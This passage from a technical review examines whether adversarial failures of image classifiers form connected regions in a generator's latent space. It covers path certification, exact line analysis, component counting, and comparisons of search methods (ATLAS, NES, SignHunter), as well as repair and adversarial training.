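| Real ships in the disc | Failures that remain | Components |
|---|---|---|
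| A vertical band from edge to edge | A piece on each side | 2 |
| The upper half of that band | A horseshoe around it | 1 |
| A disc of radius 1 in the centre | A ring | 1 |
| A vertical and a horizontal band that cross | Four corner pieces | 4 |

The classifier is the same in every row, so testing its "ship" region alone couldn't tell these cases apart. Li and colleagues similarly define the number of connected regions explicitly within a chosen subset of images, so a path outside the subset doesn't count as a connection.

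Failures can also be connected when the decision region is disconnected. Suppose the "ship" region consists of two separate discs, one containing only ships and the other only planes. The failures are the planes, which form a single disc.

In pixel space, real ship images probably don't form a wall like this band. Salvatore and colleagues found that real CIFAR-10 images of one class vary substantially in only about ten of 3,072 directions. Removing such a thin set probably wouldn't divide the space, just as taking a wire out of a room leaves the rest of the room connected. If all the remaining images that the classifier labels "ship" counted as failures, the failures might well stay connected.

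But most of that remainder is noise and blends, which have no true label. Removing these leaves only recognisable images of other things, and each kind forms another thin set. A mislabelled plane and a mislabelled dog may then be unconnected. Even two mislabelled planes are connected only if one can gradually change into the other through recognisable planes that the classifier also mislabels.

The blind spots give some reason to think that such paths exist in pixel space. Given a sequence of photographs of a dog slowly turning its head, Balasubramanian and colleagues' method would probably find, near each one, an image that looks the same but that the classifier labels "goose". If these images changed as gradually as the photographs, they would form a path of failures from near the first photograph to near the last. They might change abruptly instead, because a slight change in the photograph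 could lead the method to a very different image. These studies did not include this experiment.

### Paths that a generator cannot follow

Even a path like that would not show whether failures are connected in latent space. The blind-spot images contain small pixel changes that a generator of dogs may be unable to produce. Fawzi and colleagues' paths go through blends of photographs, and some of them end in altered noise. Swaminathan and Akgün note that their surfaces may leave the set of natural images, and even the permitted range of pixel values. Very few of these images are likely to lie on the thin sheet of images that a generator produces.

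A perfect class-conditional generator draws only 4s when the class is set to 4, so every code whose image the classifier labels 9 is a failure. There are no real 9s to exclude, and the band disappears. But the failing codes may still be disconnected, because the sheet of generated 4s can cross a connected "9" region in several places.

The width theorem cannot fill this gap, because the generator and classifier together form one network that takes 32 numbers as input and produces a 784-pixel image partway through. This network violates the theorem's first condition, however narrow the classifier is.

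## How connectedness of latent failures could be tested

Testing whether failing codes are connected requires examining a particular generator and classifier together. The basic test is to take two codes whose images fool the classifier, follow a path from one to the other, and check whether every image along the way also fools it.

### What the latent studies measured

None of the three main studies of latent failure regions reports this test among its main experiments. Slack and colleagues classified new codes from their Gaussian clouds, but as separate draws and not along a path. Speth and colleagues measured only how far their cluster centres lay from a reference point. For image classifiers, Gibson and colleagues calculated three statistics of the failures that ATLAS found:

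- Spread is the average distance between two failures.
- Spacing is the average distance from a failure to its nearest neighbour, divided by the spread.
- Margin J measures how evenly the failures' margins are distributed over 20 bands, from barely successful to most successful.

These statistics depend only on the codes the search returned, so they would be the same whether the classifier got every image between those codes right or every one wrong.

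For the ordinary MNIST classifier, ATLAS found an average of 174 failures per pair of digits, with a spread of 1.94 and a spacing of 0.63. Failures found by random sampling had a spread of 2.25, about what one would expect in a 32-dimensional box with sides of length 1, so the distances seem to be on that scale. A typical failure was about 1.2 from its nearest neighbour, which would be longer than a side of the box. A path that long could leave the failure set and re-enter it many times.

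Gibson and colleagues interpret a spacing near 0 as a few tight clusters and a spacing near 1 as an even spread. But the value also depends on the number of failures, and with two failures it is always 1. If 174 codes were drawn uniformly from the box, their spacing would be about 0.74. The measured 0.63 therefore suggests mild clustering at most, and it is compatible with the failures forming one connected component or 174 separate ones.

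### A certified path

If the margin has a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast it can change, checking a finite number of codes can prove that an entire line segment fails. Every code within a distance a/L of a failure with margin a must also fail, so the whole segment fails if these balls cover it.

Suppose a tester checks codes at intervals of h along a straight line, and each has a margin above Lh/2. Any other code on the line is within h/2 of a checked one, so its margin is lower by at most Lh/2 and is still positive. The attack therefore succeeds along the whole line.

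For example, suppose the margin is 0.8 at every checked code and L is 20 per unit of latent distance. The condition is then 0.8 > 10h, so the steps must be shorter than 0.08. If the two failures are 2 units apart, 25 equal steps would each be exactly 0.08 long, which does not meet the condition. The proof works with 26 equal steps, which require the tester to classify 27 images, including the two at the ends.

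The margins don't have to be equal. If two neighbouring codes have margins a and b, a code at distance t from the first has a margin of at least a − Lt and also at least b − L(h − t). The larger of these two bounds is lowest where they are equal, and there it is (a + b − Lh)/2. The segment is therefore certified if

a + b > Lh.

With L = 20, a step between codes with margins of 3.0 and 1.0 can be almost 0.2 long. A tester can take long steps through a region's interior and use short ones only near the boundary.

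A usable L is hard to find. With the layer-by-layer bound of 790,000 for AlexNet, the same 2-unit line would need almost a million steps, even without allowing for the generator. A tester who can only query the classifier cannot calculate L. They can substitute the steepest change between two checked codes, but this is only a lower bound on L, so the result is an estimate and not a proof.

The certificate also covers only the classifier's label, so someone still has to confirm that the images remain 4s. In the example, if the generator stretches distances by a factor of at most 5, neighbouring images are less than 0.4 apart in pixel space, and checking every few images may be enough.

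The same calculation can certify a path that changes from one wrong label to another if the tester replaces the margin for 9 with the highest score of any digit other than 4, minus the score for 4.

### Bent paths and the cost of proving a gap

If the straight line between two failures leaves the failure set, a curved path may still connect them. When Gu and Borovykh connected pairs of images inside a classifier's hidden layers, straight lines joined only 14 of the 25 pairs in an early layer, and curved paths joined the other 11. A test using only straight lines might have led them to conclude that those 11 pairs were separate.

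The nudged elastic band method would need only small changes to work on latent failures. The tester would move each code on the path perpendicular to the path, in whichever such direction raises the code's margin fastest, while keeping the codes evenly spaced. Once the lowest margin stops rising, the tester can check each step with the certificate.

If every step passes, the attack succeeds along the whole path. If the search stops with a negative margin somewhere, the result is inconclusive, because the method makes only local improvements and may have missed a longer path that succeeds.

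A search guided only by the margin could also drift into images that no longer look like 4s. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) illustrates how the choice of path affects the images, using StyleGAN2, a generator of detailed images. Straight lines in latent space produced warped images of ambiguous class midway. Paths chosen to keep pixel differences small gave incoherent blends. Measuring the differences with the internal features of an ordinary ResNet-50 worked better, but the class still changed abruptly in places. With a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, the images changed smoothly and kept a consistent meaning.

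These illustrations don't give success rates, and the paths were not meant to stay among failures. But a tester could add a similar measure to the search to favour paths on which the image stays recognisable.

Proving that two failures are separate is far harder than proving that they are connected. The tester would have to enclose one of them in a surface on which the attack never succeeds. Suppose L is 20 and every checked code on the surface has a margin of −0.8, so no failure lies within 0.04 of any checked code. Covering a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions would take about 79 such codes. Covering a sphere of the same radius in 32 dimensions would take more than 10⁴³, whereas 27 codes were enough to certify a path between two failures in the earlier example. A verifier that handles many codes at once could reduce the number of checks, but it would still have to cover the entire surface.

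### Following a segment exactly

For many networks, a tester does not need L. A network made of linear layers and ReLU units is piecewise linear, so along a straight line its scores change at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, by Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur, presents ExactLine, a method that finds every point on the line where a unit switches.

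ExactLine follows the segment through the network one layer at a time. A ReLU unit switches on or off where its input crosses zero. For example, in a layer with two units, the first unit's input might run from −1 at the start of the segment to 2 at the end, so the unit switches on a third of the way along. The second unit's input might run from 4 to −2, so it switches off two thirds of the way along. These two points cut the segment into three pieces. The layer turns each piece into another straight segment, which the next layer may cut again.

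Each output score is linear on each piece. The margin for 9 is the smallest of the nine differences between the score for 9 and the other scores. Because it is the minimum of linear functions, the margin never falls below the smaller of its two end values on a piece. The attack therefore succeeds on the whole segment exactly when the margin is positive at both ends and at every cut.

In the worst case, the number of pieces grows like dˡ for l layers of d ReLU units, but in practice most units never switch along a given line. On lines from a black image to a CIFAR-10 test image, three convolutional networks averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the calculation often takes seconds, even for networks with more than 60,000 units.

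They also show what sampling can miss. They varied the distance of an approaching plane in the input to a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The exact analysis found a range of distances where the network advised a strong left turn, with a weak left turn advised on either side. Regularly spaced samples missed this range completely. Sampling could likewise miss a short run of correct answers on a path between two failures.

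A latent segment has to pass through the generator before it reaches the classifier, which makes the test harder. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) explain in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* that the generator bends the segment into a complicated curve in pixel space, and that better generators tend to cut it into more pieces. The number of pieces could grow exponentially with the number of layers.

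Their method, ApproxLine, starts like ExactLine but replaces groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes. A box stores only the lowest and highest value for each unit, so passing it through the network takes little computation. The box also includes combinations of values that never occur on the segment, so ApproxLine may fail to prove some true claims, but whatever it does prove is correct.

Mirman and colleagues used ApproxLine to check whether a classifier that detects baldness is consistent when a head turns. They encoded a photograph and its mirror image, then joined the two codes with a line. Decoding points along this line produces images of the head at intermediate angles. Many earlier verifiers enclose all of these images in a single convex set, which must also contain the pixel-by-pixel average of the two faces. ApproxLine avoids including this nonsensical image by representing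 the curve of decoded images in separate parts, and it handled networks with nearly 100,000 neurons. To test a path between failures, one would use it to try to prove that the classifier gives the wrong label at every point along the path.

ApproxLine can also prove that at least a certain share of a segment has some property, by adding up the lengths of the pieces that certainly have it. Proving connectedness requires a share of 100%, because a proof that the classifier fails on at least 95% of a segment still allows a break in the remaining 5%.

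Both methods require the weights of every network involved, which an outside tester may not have. Many generators also end in a smooth function such as tanh, which can't be divided exactly into linear pieces, although boxes can still pass through it. Size is another limit, since the first layer of ResNet-50 alone outputs about eight times as many values as there were neurons in the networks that ApproxLine handled. Bent paths are less of a problem because a tester can build them from straight segments and check each one.

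### Counting components from samples

An approach that takes less computation uses only the positions of the failures already found. The tester chooses a joining distance, links any two failures closer together than this, and counts the connected groups in the resulting nearest-neighbour graph. The number of groups depends on the joining distance.

Persistent homology starts with every failure as its own group and records when groups merge as the joining distance grows from zero. Suppose the failures lie at 0, 1, 2, 7 and 8 on a line. At a joining distance of 1, they form two groups, one with three failures and one with two. These merge only when the distance reaches 5. Because the two groups persist over a wide range of distances, they look like separate components. The full method also tracks loops and higher-dimensional holes, but counting components requires only the merges.

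Shishaev, Shirokov and colleagues (2026), in *An ensemble of graph generative models for assisted history matching*, use this calculation in a model of an oil field. Their autoencoders turn maps of the rock's porosity and permeability into latent codes. If the codes of the training examples form one dense, connected cloud, a single generator is enough. If separate groups persist, they train several, because a search that moves between groups may cross areas where the decoder is unreliable. A path between two clusters of image failures may cross such areas too.

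The number of groups can also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026), in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, trained autoencoders on 301,539 outlines of inkjet droplets. When training included an extra term that kept similar shapes close together in latent space, no connected component contained both an intact droplet and one that had broken up, whatever the strength of the term. An autoencoder trained without the term mixed the two kinds freely. The term did not improve the reconstruction of the droplets.

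Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the separation reflects a real discontinuity between the shapes. The extra term was designed to preserve this kind of structure, so the separation partly results from the training.

The droplet codes were unusually well suited to counting because there were hundreds of thousands of examples and the trained model used only about two of its latent dimensions. Speth and colleagues preferred a small latent space, partly because clustering tends to work better in fewer dimensions, but they still needed 16 dimensions for traffic signs.

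With few samples in many dimensions, the graph and the homology can both mislead. Suppose the attack succeeded everywhere in a 32-dimensional box with sides of length 1, forming one component. If a search returned 174 random codes, they would be about 2.3 apart on average, and each would be about 1.7 from its nearest neighbour. A joining distance of 1 would almost certainly give 174 components. A distance of 2.2 would join nearly all the codes, but it would just as readily join codes on opposite sides of a layer of correctly classified codes 0.1 thick.

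More samples hardly help, because a tester would need more than 10³⁷ codes to bring nearest neighbours within about 0.1 of each other. But in two dimensions, 174 codes have nearest neighbours about 0.04 away. The method is therefore useful only if the failures vary in a few directions, which a tester would have to establish first.

The number of density clusters isn't the number of connected components either. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) applied HDBSCAN to the features of misclassified images to find one cluster per fault. HDBSCAN found 85 clusters for one MNIST classifier and 137 for another. For the first, it set aside 58 of 1,215 misclassified test digits as noise. A count of components would have to include those 58, because every failure belongs to some component.

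A better graph would link two failures only after a path test had succeeded. Every link would then be a proven connection, so the graph might overcount the components that the search had reached, but it could not undercount them. Proving that 174 failures belong to one component takes 173 successful links. At 25 new codes per link, as in the certified example, that is 4,325 queries, nearly seven times ATLAS's budget of 650. Failed path tests would add more queries, but the total would still be small for someone who can run the classifier on their own computer.

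### A generator trained to fool

One earlier experiment checked codes along lines in latent space and found high success rates throughout. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) trained a generator that produces perturbations, faint patterns that each fool a classifier when added to almost any photograph. The generator's input code has 10 numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the pattern changes each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

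Mopuri and colleagues chose two random latent codes, took 10 points on the line between them and tested the perturbation generated from each point on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For the classifiers ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, the perturbations changed gradually along the line and fooled the classifier at a consistently high rate. The researchers took this as evidence that the generator had captured the distribution of successful perturbations.

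But this result largely follows from the training. The generator's loss was high whenever a pattern failed to change the classifier's prediction, so the generator learned to produce successful patterns from codes throughout the box. For ResNet-152, patterns from 100 random codes had an average success rate of 87%, with a standard deviation of less than 3 percentage points. A line between two random codes stays inside the box, so patterns from codes on that line should succeed about as often.

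A continuous generator also maps a connected box of codes to a connected set of patterns. If successful patterns formed several separate families, the generator's outputs would either all fall within one family or include some unsuccessful patterns. The experiment therefore shows that a connected and fairly varied family of successful patterns probably exists, but it cannot rule out other, separate families.

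A generator trained only to fool the classifier might have produced nearly the same pattern every time, so Mopuri and colleagues added a second loss that rewarded patterns for affecting the classifier differently. When they gave this loss ten times its usual weight for ResNet-50, the number of labels needed to cover 95% of the wrong predictions and the remaining correct ones rose from 315 to 348, while the success rate fell from 87% to 76%. The fall could be due to gaps between families of patterns or to the weaker emphasis on fooling the classifier.

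The success rates also reveal little about any single photograph. If each of the 12 patterns on a line, including the two at the ends, fools the classifier on 87% of photographs, the share on which all 12 succeed could be anywhere from zero to 87%. A photograph might be misclassified with the patterns at both ends of the line but correctly classified with one in the middle.

Training an image generator without reference to the classifier doesn't reward it for causing classification errors, so such rewards can't explain an unbroken path of failures through its latent space. The path tests would therefore be more informative on generators like those that Slack, Speth, Gibson and their colleagues used.

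## What a region shows that repeated single attacks do not

A tester may run an attack a thousand times, collect a thousand misclassified images, and still not know how much of the generator's ordinary output lies close to a failure. A map of the failure region could help the tester estimate this. It might also include failures that repeated attacks miss, and give the developer better material for repairing the classifier.

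### How close ordinary codes are to a failure

Suppose a generator's codes come from the standard normal prior and a random code has probability p of being a failure. However the failures are arranged, the probability that a random code lies within distance r of one is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, by Alhussein, Hamza and Omar Fawzi, uses it to limit how robust any classifier can be.

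If p is 1%, then Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33, so at least half of all codes lie within 2.33 of a failure. If p is one in a million, at least half lie within 4.75. These distances don't depend on the number of dimensions, but the typical distance between two random codes grows from about 8 in 32 dimensions to 14 in 100. Relative to that typical distance, a rare failure is therefore closer in a latent space with more dimensions.

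A half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, attains the minimum exactly. Any other set of failures with the same total probability is near at least as many codes. Breaking a half-space of failures into isolated pockets would put more codes near a failure.

The table compares three invented failure sets in 32 dimensions, each with a probability of 1%:

| Codes that fail | Components | Codes within 1 of a failure | Codes within 2.33 |
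|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate above 2.33 | 1 | 9% | 50% |
| First coordinate above 2.58 or below −2.58 | 2 | 12% | 80% |
| Any coordinate above 3.60 or below −3.60 | 1 | 26% | 99.9% |

The third set is connected because it is everything outside a cube, while the second set has two components. More codes are near the third set than near the second, so we can't tell from the share of codes near a failure whether the failures are connected.

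*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* compares two ways of dividing a latent space equally between two labels. About 0.8% of codes lie within 0.01 of the other label when the boundary is flat and passes through the centre, compared with at least 63% when the labels form a checkerboard of unit cells in 100 dimensions. The paper concludes that classifiers with many disconnected regions are more vulnerable to small perturbations.

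The paper's main theorem is about changes in the predicted label, and such a change may be correct if the image has changed class too. One experiment measured how far codes in a 100-dimensional latent space had to move before a house-number classifier changed its label. A move of about 0.06 was enough for a quarter of the codes, although the theorem allowed up to 0.16. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because ten labels can't all occupy half-spaces. The inequality itself holds for any set of codes, including a failure set.

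A nearby failure may still be hard to find, because random steps are as inefficient in latent space as random noise is in pixel space. In 32 dimensions, a random step of length 2.33 typically moves a latent code only about 0.4 towards or away from a flat boundary.

Using the bound also requires an estimate of p. A list of successful attacks doesn't provide one, because the attacks were found by searching for failures. Random draws from the prior provide one if failures are common enough to appear among them. For rarer failures, a tester could fit a surrogate, as ATLAS does, and average its predicted probability of failure over many codes from the prior. A good map could add this estimate to a list of attacks, but the estimate would be only as accurate as the surrogate.

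### Coverage with 650 queries

An attacker may need only one failure. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for instance, optimises an image's latent code in a pretrained diffusion model's autoencoder to produce an adversarial image that also fools other classifiers. A tester usually wants many different failures, and could get them by continuing such an attack after its first success.

Gibson and colleagues compared ATLAS, which models the margin as it searches, with four other methods:

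- NES queries random points around the current code, uses the answers to estimate the direction in which the margin rises fastest, and steps that way.
- SignHunter chooses whether to push each coordinate up or down. It flips the choice for whole groups of coordinates and keeps the flips that raise the margin.
- BayesOpt fits Gaussian processes, as ATLAS does, but uses them to look for the highest margin and stops at its first success.
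- Uniform sampling draws codes at random from the search box.

Each method had 650 queries for each of 20 pairs of source and target class. These are the averages for the ordinary MNIST classifier, without BayesOpt, which returns at most one failure per pair:

| Method | Failures found | Spread | Spacing | Margin J | Pairs with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 174 | 1.94 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 95% |
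| NES | 226 | 1.14 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 75% |
| SignHunter | 255 | 2.99 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 100% |
| Uniform sampling | 1.2 | 2.25 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 26% |

ATLAS is a poor choice for finding a single failure. BayesOpt succeeded on every MNIST pair after a median of 36 queries, and SignHunter after 60, while ATLAS needed 164. But some BayesOpt runs took much longer to finish. On the ordinary ImageNet classifier, Gibson and colleagues stopped two of its 20 runs after about 12 hours. The slowest ATLAS run took 37 minutes, and no NES or SignHunter run took more than two minutes.

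ATLAS also found fewer failures than NES and SignHunter on all five classifiers tested. Its failures were less spread out than SignHunter's on MNIST and both CIFAR-10 classifiers, but more spread out on both ImageNet classifiers. Gibson and colleagues argue that ATLAS still returns the most representative set. Its failures were farther apart than those of NES and more evenly spaced than those of SignHunter. They also had the most even range of margins on every classifier except the ordinary ImageNet one, where NES did better.

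SignHunter's failures form tighter groups than their larger number alone would explain. If 255 codes were drawn uniformly from the MNIST box, their spacing would be about 0.73, almost the same as for 174. The tighter grouping may arise because SignHunter normally tests only the corners of the box, and late in a search two successive queries often differ in a few coordinates. Testing corners would also explain why its failures are farther apart on average than random ones.

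Spacing has to be read alongside spread. NES scores almost as well as ATLAS on spacing because its failures fill a much smaller neighbourhood fairly evenly. Uniform sampling's 0.92 means little, since it comes from very few failures.

Even spacing cannot be used to count components either. All four methods searched the same generator and classifier, so the true number of components for each pair of digits was the same, but the spacing ranged from 0.27 to 0.92. Spacing depends mainly on where each search puts its queries.

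The number of failures found depends on the search method, so it does not measure a region's size. Gibson and colleagues write that ATLAS measures the accessibility and size of failure regions under a fixed query budget, but on MNIST the count ranged from 1.2 to 255 across methods. Only uniform sampling directly estimates the share of the box that fails, which was about 0.2% here.

A better test of coverage would measure what fraction of independently drawn failures each method's results could predict. Gibson and colleagues measured this for the surrogate, but only on the mathematical benchmarks. Random sampling could give an estimate for images too. At the observed rate, 100,000 random codes per MNIST pair would contain about 185 failures on average, and a small digit classifier can label that many images quickly. A tester could check how many of those failures the ATLAS surrogate predicted,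 then fit the same kind of surrogate to SignHunter's queries and compare. Without such a test, the image results show that ATLAS distributes its failures differently, but not that it has mapped more of the region.

### Patterns in a set of failures

Gibson and colleagues also looked for features that the failures share. When they used ATLAS to search for stingrays that an ImageNet classifier would label as great white sharks, every image they examined showed a stingray from above, in open water. They infer that the classifier probably relies on the ocean rather than on a shark's features.

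A single misclassified stingray could not have suggested this pattern, but the set doesn't establish it either. Photographs of stingrays often show water, so the generator probably draws water behind most stingrays, including those the classifier gets right. If 95% of correctly classified stingrays also had an ocean background, finding one in every failure would be weak evidence that the background causes the errors. A tester would need to compare the two groups, or change only the background and see whether the label changes. Booth and colleagues did something similar when they removed the red cylinder from their scene.

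The pattern might also have appeared in a list of separate attacks. NES and SignHunter found more failures than ATLAS on the same classifier, and Gibson and colleagues did not report examining those images for common features. A varied set should make it easier to tell a general weakness from a peculiarity of one small neighbourhood. To show that ATLAS has this advantage, researchers would have to give people each method's set of images without naming the method, then test how well the patterns people see predict new failures.

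### Repairing a region

Defuse, the method that groups failures with a Gaussian mixture, offers the most direct comparison between using regions and using single failures. Slack and colleagues drew 256 new images from each misclassification region and gave them all the label that people had assigned to the region. They then continued training the classifier to reduce

(loss on the original training data) + λ · (loss on the images from the regions).

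A larger λ puts more weight on the repair. They tried 17 values, from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1,000. For comparison, they also continued training on the single failures that people had labelled, again trying a range of values. They then tested each classifier on another 256 images from every region:

| Data | Measure | Before repair | Trained on single failures | Trained on regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Accuracy in the regions | 29.1% | 58.3% | 96.4% |
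| MNIST digits | Ordinary test accuracy | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Accuracy in the regions | 31.2% | 65.4% | 99.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Ordinary test accuracy | 93.2% | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| German traffic signs | Accuracy in the regions | 27.8% | not tested | 85.6% |
| German traffic signs | Ordinary test accuracy | 98.7% | not tested | 97.7% |

Slack and colleagues conclude that the clustering is critical to the repair, but the test favours Defuse because the training and test images came from the same clusters. For house numbers, they all came from the clusters' tiny cores, so the test images closely resembled those used for the repair. The 99.9% accuracy on house numbers could mean that the classifier has nearly memorized six small areas.

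Every image from a region gets the same label, even if it shows another digit or no clear digit. A classifier trained on that label is marked correct for repeating it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore also be agreement with doubtful labels, especially for house numbers, where people often disagreed.

The two training sets probably also differed greatly in size. The 19 digit regions supplied 4,864 images, while the single failures presumably came from the 440 images that people had labelled, ten from each of the 44 original clusters. If so, the higher accuracy could be due largely to having about eleven times as many training images.

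In practice, the larger training set may be the main benefit of a region. Once people have labelled ten images, the generator can produce hundreds more with the same presumed label and little extra effort. Someone with 440 single failures needs more labelling to get a larger set. The comparison is a reasonable way to measure what a given amount of labelling can achieve, but it can't separate the benefit of finding a region from the benefit of having more images.

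The ordinary test results show no wider benefit from the regions. On MNIST, accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points with either repair, so the gain probably came from the three extra rounds of training. On house numbers, both repairs slightly reduced accuracy.

Ordinary accuracy on traffic signs fell by one percentage point, which Slack and colleagues count as a minor effect. The error rate rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, or about 63 more errors on the 6,315 test signs. Whether the repair is worth the added errors depends on how often a car would encounter signs like those in the repaired regions.

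A stricter test would hold out whole regions, or search the repaired classifier again for new ones. If the regions had only shrunk or moved slightly, a second search should find them. Slack and colleagues report neither test. Testing with a different generator would also help, because a classifier can learn to recognize the thin 6s that one generator produces and still fail on thin 6s drawn another way.

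### Classifiers trained to resist attacks

At each step of adversarial training, an attack changes the current images within a permitted range to make the classifier's loss as high as possible, and the classifier then learns from the changed images. Gibson and colleagues tested two classifiers trained in this way against changes of up to 8 of the 255 steps in pixel brightness.

The CIFAR-10 classifier is from Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues' *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). They added a million images from a diffusion model to the 50,000 real training images, and accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 60.7%. The ImageNet classifier is a ResNet-50 from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020).

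The table gives the average number of failures per class pair:

| Classifier | ATLAS | NES | SignHunter | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 72 | 94 | 257 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 203 | 283 | 307 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 86 | 176 | 184 | 18.9 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 115 | 145 | 195 | 15.3 |

On CIFAR-10, all four methods found more failures in the adversarially trained classifier. The difference for ATLAS is large, about five standard errors if the class pairs are treated as independent samples. On ImageNet, ATLAS and SignHunter found more failures in the adversarially trained classifier, while NES and uniform sampling found fewer. The ImageNet increase for ATLAS is less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

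Lower accuracy on unaltered images could explain the CIFAR-10 result, but the gap in that accuracy between the two classifiers is smaller than it first appears. Gibson and colleagues report 93.65% for the ordinary classifier and 60.75% for the adversarially trained one. The second figure almost exactly matches the accuracy under attack that Rebuffi and colleagues report for this type of network. They put the network's accuracy on unaltered images at 86.0%, or 87.3% for a version also trained on spliced images.

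Assuming 86.0% accuracy, the adversarially trained classifier makes about 2.2 times as many ordinary errors as the other classifier. Uniform sampling found 2.1 times as many latent failures, so the volume of the failure set seems to have grown roughly in line with the general error rate, although the estimate is imprecise because it uses so few random failures. ATLAS found 2.8 times as many, but a guided search doesn't find failures in proportion to their volume, so this need not mean that the training made failures disproportionately common. Adversarial training may also make the margin vary more smoothly, which would help a surrogate to predict it.

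The two CIFAR-10 classifiers differ in design as well as in training. The ordinary one is a ResNet-50, while the adversarially trained one is a Wide ResNet, a shallower network with more units per layer. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

The ImageNet comparison is cleaner because both classifiers are ResNet-50s. The ordinary one classified 76.1% of unaltered images correctly and the trained one 54.5%, so the trained classifier made almost twice as many errors, but uniform sampling found slightly fewer failures in it. Gibson and colleagues counted a failure only when the classifier chose one particular wrong label out of 999 possible ones, so many of the extra errors may have involved other labels.

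A tester could examine the effect of accuracy more closely with other networks from the same source. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* released ResNet-50s trained against five sizes of pixel change, and their accuracy on unaltered images falls from 73.7% to 54.5% as the changes get larger. Running the same searches on all five would show whether latent failures increase steadily as accuracy falls. The tester would also need ordinarily trained networks with matching accuracy for comparison.

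Gibson and colleagues draw the more limited conclusion that adversarial training did not eliminate targeted failure regions. Judging by the classifier's labels, the many successful latent codes support this conclusion, but they don't show that the failures form connected regions.

Earlier measurements suggest why training against pixel changes might leave latent failures in place. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. For each, it calculated the distance within which a quarter of generated images changed label:

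| Kind of change | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the pixels, as a share of the image's size | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| Change through the generator, as a share of the image's size | 0.59% | 0.83% |
| Change to the latent code, as a share of the code's length | 0.30% | 0.36% |

Training made the classifier ten times as robust to arbitrary pixel changes, but only 1.2 times as robust to changes in the latent code. The generator apparently can't produce most of the fine pixel patterns that the training protects against, so this protection has little effect on a latent search. Here too, the failures counted are changes in the predicted label, and some of those changes may be correct.

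### Training against latent failures

If training on pixel attacks doesn't remove latent failures, a natural step is to train on the latent failures themselves. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reviews earlier work that puts a generator inside the training loop, and a method that searches a generator's output for worst-case changes.

*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* compares two ways of training a detector of AI-generated images. One version was trained on latent failures, and others were trained on errors from three pixel-space attacks, with several limits on the size of the change. Every version generalised better than a detector without adversarial training, which had an average score of 79.2, but the pixel attacks produced substantially smaller gains than the latent failures.

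This result supports training on failures found in latent space, but it is not evidence that those failures form regions, since their latent codes showed no distinct cluster when plotted. Separate failures scattered through latent space may therefore be enough to improve a detector. The comparison also measured only how well the detector generalised, so it does not show whether another latent search would still find failures.

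Other current work uses generators to improve adversarial training without collecting latent failures. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers to align their internal features with those of a diffusion model, which consistently improved adversarial training across the datasets and settings tested. Rebuffi and colleagues likewise used their generated images to add variety to the training data, and did not select images that an earlier classifier had misclassified.

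Gibson and colleagues leave training on the failures ATLAS finds to future work. They could test whether the map itself helps by training one copy of a classifier on images sampled from the mapped region and another on the same number of failures from NES or SignHunter, with people checking the labels in both sets. They could then run a new search on both copies, using a second generator, to see which has fewer failures left.
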